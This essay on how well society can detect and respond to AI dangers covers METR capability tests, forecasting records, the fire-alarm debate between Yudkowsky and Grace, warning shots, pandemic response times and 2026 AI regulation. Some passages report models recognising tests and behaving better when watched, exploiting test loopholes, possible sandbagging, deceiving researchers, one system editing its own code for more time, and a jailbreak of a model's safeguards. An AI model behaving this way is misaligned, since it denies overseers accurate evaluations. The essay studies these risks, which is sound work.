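The usual size of this effect is unclear. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argued that much of the practical progress in 2025 came from better tools around the models. Its author had missed METR's tests of models inside two of the most popular tools, Claude Code and Codex, and found the result "really surprising". The effect may therefore be smaller than many users think, at least on METR's tasks.

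### Tests that become too easy

When models solve nearly every task in a test, evaluators can no longer tell a strong model from a much stronger one. METR ran into this problem in 2026. Most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR introduced a larger set in January, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already noted that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks.

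*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference equal to about 13 months of progress at the current doubling time. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

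In November, METR introduced longer and harder tasks. It again found rapid progress, but said in the title of its update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same coding and optimisation tasks. Human performance is therefore of little use for telling the best models apart.

One comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that fewer and fewer people can do the longest, hardest tasks, which makes it difficult to establish how long they should take. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might distort the doubling time. Even if the times were accurate, the scale would be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going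 from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Work that computers cannot score automatically is even harder to test. METR asked models to grade philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Developers also find it harder to train models on such work, because the usual method relies on automatic checking. Models are therefore weakest, for now, where evaluators would find it hardest to notice an improvement. Judgement is one of those areas, and poor judgement kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2.

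### Models that recognise a test

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brought together more than 100 experts under a mandate from the governments that attended the first AI Safety Summit. It found that reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct", as quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Some can behave differently when they are being tested, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

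Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, evaluators would see about two cases of misbehaviour, instead of the 20 they would see if the model recognised none of the tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem, because a model would have to fail on purpose to hide an ability, and evaluators can look for signs of that. When METR tested GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, and also uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence in the results. But reviewing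 a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing. Anthropic also accepts in its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

METR publishes time horizons only for models that the public can use, so its trend leaves out models that companies use only internally. If a company uses a model for six months before releasing it, then at the current doubling time the best internal model will have a time horizon about three times as long as that of the best public one. A company would want to keep its best model to itself mainly for AI research, which could also speed up everything else.

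Anthropic has given METR inside access, with limits on what it may publish. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. This is a fair concern, but without that evidence outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

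The same investigation led to a disagreement about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, and METR's measure of capability doubles in about 16 weeks. A few days later, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold either.

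So even people with unusually good access disagreed about whether there had been a warning sign. Anthropic had also changed its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons since its previous risk report, which makes its verdicts harder to compare over time.

### How forecasts have fared

If tests mainly measure what models can do now, people who need years to prepare have to rely on forecasts. The best-documented record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. In a 2025 follow-up, the institute reported the probability that each group had given to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

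| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave each of these results less than an even chance, and the superforecasters did worse on all four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities together gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation wrongly treats the results as independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have underestimated all four, so the table is better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

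Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was little more than a quarter of that. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

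Simple extrapolation from GPT-5's horizon would have worked well. Greenblatt put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days. Extending the horizon at that rate for 15 months gives about 24 hours in November 2026, close to the 27 hours that METR reported. The long-run doubling time of 210 days would have given only about 10 hours, so a forecaster had to notice that the trend had steepened.

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. The November figure suggests that the forecast was good and that she abandoned it because of one noisy measurement. The match could be partly luck, since METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

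These successful forecasts are evidence that AI progress can be predicted about a year ahead. But they predicted test scores, and nobody can tell from a horizon of 27 hours which harms have become possible. The biology tests address that question more directly, and Anthropic acted on them before anybody had shown that its models could help create a novel weapon. It released Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and restricted direct access to Mythos to vetted users. Even a late warning left enough time for these safeguards, because a company can add them in the weeks between a test and a release.

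## Do people act when a warning comes?

A company can add safeguards to its own model when a test result worries it, but most other defences need many people to agree that a danger is real and act at roughly the same time. In 2017, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would not agree and act in this way for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any intellectual work people can. He expected the signs that AGI was coming to remain open to dispute until somebody had built it.

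### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky observes that people leave a building when a fire alarm rings but hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door, even though the smoke is stronger evidence of fire. He couldn't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire. He attributes the difference to common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He thinks people who stay put when they see smoke are mostly afraid of looking silly, though they may believe they are unsure whether there is a fire.

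He was arguing against researchers who wanted to leave safety work until AGI was closer. They would need to recognize from some later event that it was time to start, and he gave several reasons why no event would make that clear.

Even the people who make a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Fermi put the odds against a chain reaction in uranium at 90%, and three years later he ran one in Chicago. When people say "fifty years" in such cases, they roughly mean that they can't see how to do it, and they can feel that way whether the event is two years away or fifty.

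These examples are a little less damning than they look. Wright was discouraged after a poor season of glider tests. Fermi gave his 10% estimate while explaining to Szilard why he had said "Nuts!", weeks before the Columbia measurements. After those measurements, he agreed to hold back a paper. His estimate was also a reason to act. Isidor Rabi, another physicist in the room, objected that 10% is not a remote possibility if we may die of it.

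Yudkowsky's next reason is that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in the field know, while everyone else judges by their own knowledge. In December 1942, a good physicist outside the Manhattan Project could have thought nuclear energy was decades away even though the Chicago pile was already running. Anyone who judges AI by public models can similarly underestimate how close a breakthrough is when companies have better models in-house.

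Researchers also judge difficulty by their present tools. Yudkowsky estimated that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. Work at the frontier always feels hard, so that feeling is weak evidence of how far away AGI is.

He also suspected that most confident forecasts were not based on any real model. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within months a paper reported 70%. The forecast was narrowly correct, as models passed 90% in 2019,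 soon after the two years ended.

A survey of 352 researchers also suggests that they lack a firm view of the future. Those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave a median of 121 years, while those asked about every task gave 44. The first group had just answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their answer later, but those questions should have had less effect if the researchers' views were firm.

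Impressive results are also open to interpretation. When a computer does something that people thought required general intelligence, they learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that the task was easier than it seemed. Yudkowsky thought the 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov showed mostly that chess was easier than it seemed. He thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best players at Go, was stronger evidence that AI had advanced, but he accepted that others could reasonably disagree. He concluded that people could dispute every sign of AGI, and that nothing short of AGI itself would make it common knowledge that the time to act had come.

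He added that a society that ignores a danger thirty years away is unlikely to become competent when it is five years away. People who plan to start later should therefore practise now, by spending a couple of hours every six months working out the best plan they can and publishing it.

The arguments about forecasting are strong. The inference that people will not act because the signs will be open to dispute is weaker, since it depends on how people respond to something ambiguous when others are present.

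### The smoke experiment

Yudkowsky's evidence for that step is an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while white smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Of the ten who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one (10%) did. *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008) quotes the experimenters' description of the other nine, who kept working on their questionnaires for the full six minutes while coughing, rubbing their eyes and waving the fumes away from their faces.

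In a third version, three real participants sat together, and in five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke. If each person had acted independently and as readily as people did alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody did in only 38%, about what we would expect if each person had a 15% chance of acting. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

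The cause is less clear than the effect. Students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. They took it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a gas to make them answer truthfully. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others. Latané and Darley thought that people are less likely to see something as dangerous when those around them look calm. In an earlier experiment, they let people overhear what sounded like a seizure in another room. People who believed that others could hear it too were slower to help. Embarrassment explains that result poorly, because nobody could see what they did.

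Kinateder and Warren (2016) repeated the test with an actual fire alarm in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*. They told 150 volunteers that the study was about visual attention, and ten minutes into the task the alarm went off. Half of the volunteers were in a real room and half in a virtual copy of it.

| Situation when the alarm rang | People who left, out of 50 |
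|---|---|
| Alone | 26 |
| With a companion who ignored the alarm | 9 |
| With a companion who left | 38 |

This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's account of alarms. In the real room, 91% of people recognised the sound as a fire alarm, and only 20% thought it was part of the experiment. Overall, barely half of the people who were alone walked out. A single calm companion reduced that share to 18%, and a companion who left raised it by about as much.

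Adetooto, Woo and colleagues, in *Physiological Arousal or Social Influence* (2026), tested whether fear makes people leave when an alarm sounds. They had 22 volunteers write about a frightening memory for twelve minutes, measured their heart rate, skin conductance and temperature, and then set off an alarm. None of these measures predicted who would leave, but whether a volunteer's companion left did. The odds of leaving were about 22 times as high when the companion left, but this estimate is very uncertain because the sample was so small, and the data fit anything from slightly over one to several hundred times.

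The presence of other people does not always make us less likely to help. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect that disappeared in certain dangerous emergencies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a study of street-camera footage from three countries in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten violent incidents.

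That finding is compatible with most bystanders holding back. If each of twenty bystanders has an 11% chance of stepping in, at least one will do so 90% of the time. One person may be enough to stop a fight, but a treaty or a law needs the support of many people. Street violence is also unmistakable, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about signs that, like the smoke, people can explain away.

### Grace's reply

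Katja Grace, who led the survey of 352 researchers and much of AI Impacts' work on discontinuities, answered the essay at length. Grace (2021) accepts that people act less on a danger when others are watching, and doesn't predict that a fire alarm for AGI will appear. But she argues that people rarely need one, even for fires.

People often ignore real alarms. When the Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant. According to an evacuation expert, diners who had paid for their meals saw the smoke and heard the alarms but thought they had time to finish eating. Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation is. She suspects that alarms work mostly by waking sleeping people and, in schools and offices, by showing that someone in authority wants everybody out. In one filmed experiment, people sat through an alarm, then moved quickly when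 a person in a safety vest told them to go.

In Grace's account, people usually deal with ambiguous danger by talking. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, a third gets up to look, and the group becomes more or less worried as it learns more. Whole societies do the same over years, as they did with the early bans on CFC sprays. Concern about recombinant DNA, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another, began with a few biologists who were uneasy about certain experiments. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to stop the riskiest ones, and the next year scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. There had been no accident, and some scientists opposed the rules throughout.

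The first few people to act matter a great deal, as a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. Imagine 100 people in a room, each of whom will leave once a certain number of others have left. One will leave without waiting for anyone, another after one person has left, another after two, and so on up to 99. The first person walks out, then the second, and soon the room is empty. But if the person who needed one other to leave first needs two instead, the first person walks out and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, and an observer who asked everyone how worried they were could not have predicted which one would leave.

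Grace and Yudkowsky therefore agree that social pressure delays action and that an unmistakable sign is unlikely. But Yudkowsky expected the uncertainty, and the awkwardness of acting on it, to stay much the same until very near the end, while Grace expects both to change as evidence builds up and more people speak out. Yudkowsky would have someone who is still unconvinced act despite feeling uncertain. Grace thinks that person should correct for the bias towards calm and then follow the evidence, and that the absence of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act.

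Grace also isn't certain that the group is the one that's wrong. People on their own may be too jumpy, and there was no fire in the smoke experiment.

The experiments favour Grace's account of how alarms work. The larger question is whether people act quickly enough, and on that the two positions are closer than they seem, because the process Grace describes can work well and still finish too late. She says in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that society will act together too late.

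### Warning shots

A warning shot is a smaller accident or alarming event that shows a larger danger is real while there is still time to act. Many people expect one to speed up the response. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, discuss this in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it.

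Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills many people. AI companies could reply that the real danger was bad users, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that the model was too stupid to notice and that they need to build a smarter one. Either response would speed up the work that Yudkowsky and Soares most want to stop.

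The argument is plausible, but the possible lessons overlap more than it implies. Compulsory testing, limits on release and a regulator with technical staff would be sensible responses to terrorists, and once in place they would also help against an AI that escaped its developers' control.

Accidents have led to lasting reform. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The law did not require companies to test a medicine for safety before selling it. Congress changed that in 1938, and manufacturers have since had to show that new drugs are safe. A reform bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933, so legislators had something ready to revise and pass.

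*Will there be warning shots?* gives the Apollo 1 fire as an engineering example. The fire killed the three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. Investigators traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that the fire was deadly because of the pure-oxygen atmosphere, the flammable materials in the cabin and a hatch that could not be opened under pressure. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Air-crash investigators also trace the causes of accidents, and fatal accidents in American aviation are now rarer than one in twenty million flight hours.

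Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases support their view. NASA understood every part of its rocket and was already close to a working design, so it could learn what to fix from one terrible failure. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. This is a good objection to relying on accidents to produce an engineering solution, but a weaker one to expecting them to lead to a law. Congress was able to require safety tests in 1938 even though nobody could predict from first principles which chemicals were poisonous.

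Yudkowsky and Soares's best counterexample is virus research. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts already worried about gain-of-function research, which in its most dangerous form makes viruses deadlier or more contagious to study them. The pandemic then killed millions, and scientists could not rule out that it had begun with a laboratory leak. Banning the riskiest experiments seemed to require little sacrifice, since few researchers do such work and Yudkowsky and Soares consider its benefits negligible. Yet in August 2025 they found that the research was continuing around the world "largely unfettered" and that the issue had become more political.

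The American record is more mixed than that. In October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax and bird flu in government laboratories that killed nobody, the United States paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017. In May 2025 a presidential order halted federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules. Neither step bound other countries or privately funded laboratories. The government acted within months of some harmless accidents, but took more than five years to go comparably far after the covid-19 pandemic began. The size of the shock evidently mattered less than whether people could agree on its cause, which nobody disputed in the case of the anthrax.

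A shock can also produce a drastic response to something else. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq. Some officials had already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning shot could lead to a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, if people inside governments are prepared to use the opportunity. The 1938 drug law supports them on this point.

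### The Lemoine effect

*The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that an early alarm can make a later one harder to raise. It names this pattern after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed in 2022 for saying that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. As it describes the pattern, the most easily alarmed person raises a concern too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is not yet advanced enough to justify it. When the technology improves, they keep dismissing the concern because they already think of it as foolish.

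Yudkowsky and Soares believe this has already happened with deception and attempts to escape human control. Around 2010, people said the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since deceived the researchers testing them, and a research system from Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to give itself more time. These incidents were small, often in contrived settings, and prompted little response. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a more recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face a warning shot that might be "the jolt society needs", though its author still thought society was mostly not waking up.

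The Lemoine effect contradicts Grace's account. In her model, the first person to speak suffers socially but makes it easier for the next, whereas in the Lemoine effect the first person makes it harder. Both happen, and which one dominates probably depends on whether the next speaker brings new evidence or more authority. The fear that AI could kill everyone is a test case. Yudkowsky was among those who raised it in the 2000s, when the technology was nowhere near capable of it, and for years many researchers treated it as science fiction. The fear revived anyway, which suggests that the Lemoine effect is not always decisive.

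### The reaction in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said the two companies were not acting responsibly and were intent on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. Two days later, the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026).

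Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to SiliconANGLE. Fermi gave a chain reaction about the same chance in 1939 and thought that was a reason to play the danger down. Hubinger stated his estimate publicly while still working for the company.

Several insiders had left with warnings before Coxon did. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference in reaction to the public mood. In 2023 hardly anyone objected to data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Three separate polling efforts found that in February and March 2026, American opinion on them went from an even three-way split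 to majority opposition for the first time. Coxon was therefore addressing people who already had a grievance against the industry.

This fits Granovetter's model, in which the same act can lead everyone in one group to follow and no one in another. It also partly fits Yudkowsky's 2017 prediction that any general panic about AI would arise by coincidence and centre on lesser dangers. Still, four waves of resignations are too few to show that data centres were the cause. AI had also become far more capable since 2023, which is a good reason to take the same warning more seriously.

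The episode did not make the danger common knowledge. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Coxon was sincere but thought complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing. He thought it would be better to debate AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure or attacks using biological agents. Yudkowsky was right that informed people would go on disagreeing, but less right that talking about the danger would be awkward, since a senior researcher at a leading company could now discuss human extinction without embarrassment. His essay allowed that such talk might become acceptable very shortly before AGI arrived, so the episode counts against him only if AGI is still some way off.

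Grace's account fits the reaction better. In 2021 she had suggested that a respected figure taking a public stand would work more like a fire alarm than a technical milestone such as AlphaGo would. Here, one person spoke, a more senior one agreed, and many others followed, without an accident or new test result to set them off.

But an alarm in a building comes with an instruction to leave, and Forlini complained that Coxon's post included no instructions. Some politicians were more specific. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Like the drug bill of 1933, another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was already available when the public started paying attention. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, subtitled "Hearing The Fire Alarm", had discussed it some weeks before the uproar.

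## Why is it hard to prepare once a danger is plain?

After most informed people accept that a danger is real, they still have to understand how it does harm, invent a defence, produce it, agree to use it and put it in place. The response time is the total time these steps take, and some can overlap. Governments can usually find money within weeks in an emergency, so the response time depends largely on which steps money can shorten.

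| Part of the response | What money and extra people can do |
|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Run more studies at once, but not make a slow effect appear sooner |
| Inventing a defence | Try several designs in parallel, which helps if existing knowledge is enough for one of them to work |
| Producing it | A great deal, especially if somebody pays for factories before the design has passed its tests |
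| Agreeing to use it | Very little, because people have to persuade each other |
| Deploying it | Provide more staff and equipment, but not make every patient or owner accept the defence |

Suppose a response takes 24 months, with 12 months of work that people can share and 12 months of waiting, such as for a trial to finish or a law to take effect. Doubling the workforce cuts the total to 18 months at best. Ten times the workforce cuts it to a little over 13, and more money can't bring it below 12. The waiting is an example of what Ord calls serial depth.

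Money doesn't guarantee success at the invention stage either. When the US government announced in April 1984 that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and foundations have since spent billions of dollars on the search, but there is still no licensed HIV vaccine, whereas a COVID-19 vaccine was available in less than a year. HIV is a difficult target because it mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells.

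### How the COVID-19 vaccines came so quickly

| Date | Step | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai publishes the genome of the virus | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design of a vaccine | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives it | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Its final-stage trial begins | 198 |
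| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech | 326 |
| 18 December 2020 | The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine | 342 |
| Early November 2021 | Half of the world's people have had a first dose of some vaccine | About 660 |

Making and testing trial batches took up most of the time between the design and the authorisation. The American programme Operation Warp Speed saved time by paying companies to manufacture doses before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked, so production overlapped with testing. Moderna also enrolled about 30,000 volunteers in its final trial. Researchers can judge a vaccine once enough participants have caught the disease, so doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves the wait.

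However, American regulators also wanted two months of safety data after the last dose for at least half of the participants, and Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart. Those two periods add up to about three months, no matter how many people volunteer.

The two-day design time is misleading, because researchers had already done most of the inventing. In 1990 they got mice to make proteins from injected messenger RNA, the molecule these vaccines use. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter the molecule so that it provoked less inflammation. By 2017 scientists working on MERS, a related coronavirus, had learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. A drug approved in 2018 proved that tiny particles of fat could carry RNA into patients' cells. Some of this work was deliberate preparation for another coronavirus,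 but much of it had other purposes. If the science had still been at its 1990 level in January 2020, eleven months would have been far too little time to develop the vaccines.

Supplying the COVID-19 vaccines took about as long as testing them had. When half of the world had received a first dose, fewer than one in twenty people in low-income countries had. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have without the pandemic. The vaccines came too late for many of them, but *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccination prevented nearly 20 million deaths in its first year. A late defence can do that much good only if most people survive long enough to use it.

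### What a week of delay costs

While a danger grows exponentially, waiting t days multiplies it by 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time in days. If infections double every 3.5 days, a government that waits a week faces four times as many. If infections then halve every 14 days under lockdown, it takes 28 days to bring them back to where they were before the delay, so waiting one week adds four weeks of lockdown.

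Britain locked down on 23 March 2020. Its public inquiry into the pandemic reported in November 2025 that, according to modelling, a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July, by 48%, or about 23,000. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that acting a week earlier in the United States would have prevented roughly half of the deaths reported there by early May.

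A 48% reduction corresponds to slightly less than one doubling in the week, whereas the simple calculation gives two. The difference is probably because the government had asked people on 16 March to avoid unnecessary contact, which slowed the spread before the lockdown. The estimate also assumes that people would have obeyed an earlier lockdown just as well, which is less certain. Britain had reported 55 deaths by 16 March and 335 by 23 March. Those deaths came from infections about three weeks earlier, so the death count that people used to judge whether a lockdown was proportionate lagged far behind the epidemic.

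### Collingridge's dilemma

Sometimes the defence against a dangerous technology is to change the technology itself, which tends to get harder as more people use it, as it did with leaded petrol. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) gives the best-known account of this problem. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, it is often "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018).

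Early ignorance of a technology's dangers is partly unavoidable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only as people build them into products, deploy them widely and fit them into social and economic life. The process that reveals the harm therefore also makes it hard to undo.

Collingridge traced the later inflexibility to several causes. One is entrenchment, in which people adapt other technologies to the first and then can't change it without changing the others. The internet's addressing system is an example. Its designers allowed for about 4.3 billion addresses. That was clearly going to be too few, so engineers published a replacement in the 1990s. But every network, router and website had to support the new system before anyone could drop the old one, and in 2025 only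 about half of Google's users were connecting through the new one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the internet's history to argue that early design choices in AI could have similarly lasting effects.

When lead times are long, many units can be under construction before the first one's faults appear. If a power station takes ten years to build and a country starts one every year, it will have nine or ten under construction when the first begins to operate. Large scale makes each mistake expensive and leaves fewer chances to learn from small ones. Competition discourages any company or country from giving up a useful technology alone. Joliot's refusal to join Szilard's secrecy pact showed this even before there was a product to sell.

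Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency, and CFCs were an exception to both sides of it. Chemists predicted the harm before anyone observed it, and developed countries largely gave up CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, although refrigerators and foam depended on them. Manufacturers could find substitutes for most uses, and the treaty meant that no country had to act alone. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can later reverse or correct. That advice is sensible for most technologies, but it helps little with one whose first serious failure might be permanent.

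### How long AI laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months after the proposal. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, and these began to apply in August 2025. Many of the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

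| Law | Proposed | Signed | Main duties for developers of leading models begin | Months from proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

California was faster partly because it had started earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which appeared in June 2025. Legislators added most of SB 53's requirements in July. The last stage therefore took less than six months, but it built on more than a year of argument.

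These laws also impose fairly light duties on developers, mostly to publish safety plans and report incidents. Stronger measures take longer to begin. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law, Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

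At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow 32-fold (five doublings) in the 18 months before most of the Act applied. The delay gives a new regulator time to hire staff and companies time to learn what the rules require. Some of that work can begin while a bill is still in Congress, but the regulator can't hire evaluators until it exists.

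### The order of June 2026

Governments can act much faster when they already have the legal power. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department concerning its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Until then, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable.

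The department used a letter that tells a company it needs an export licence for a particular product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. The licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said it could comply only by shutting the models off for everybody. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

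Acting so quickly left less time to understand the danger. According to the Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable's safeguards that let the model identify software flaws. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a government that skips outside review loses a chance to discover its mistakes.

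Access returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to Thomas and colleagues, Anthropic agreed in exchange to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

The order was quick to carry out because it stopped something and nobody had to build anything. One company ran the models on computers it controlled, and customers could fall back on its older models. The company could not have shut off a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The order could also only delay the danger. During those 19 days, somebody still had to work out better safeguards or repair the software that such models could attack.

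### Software flaws that AI finds faster than people can fix

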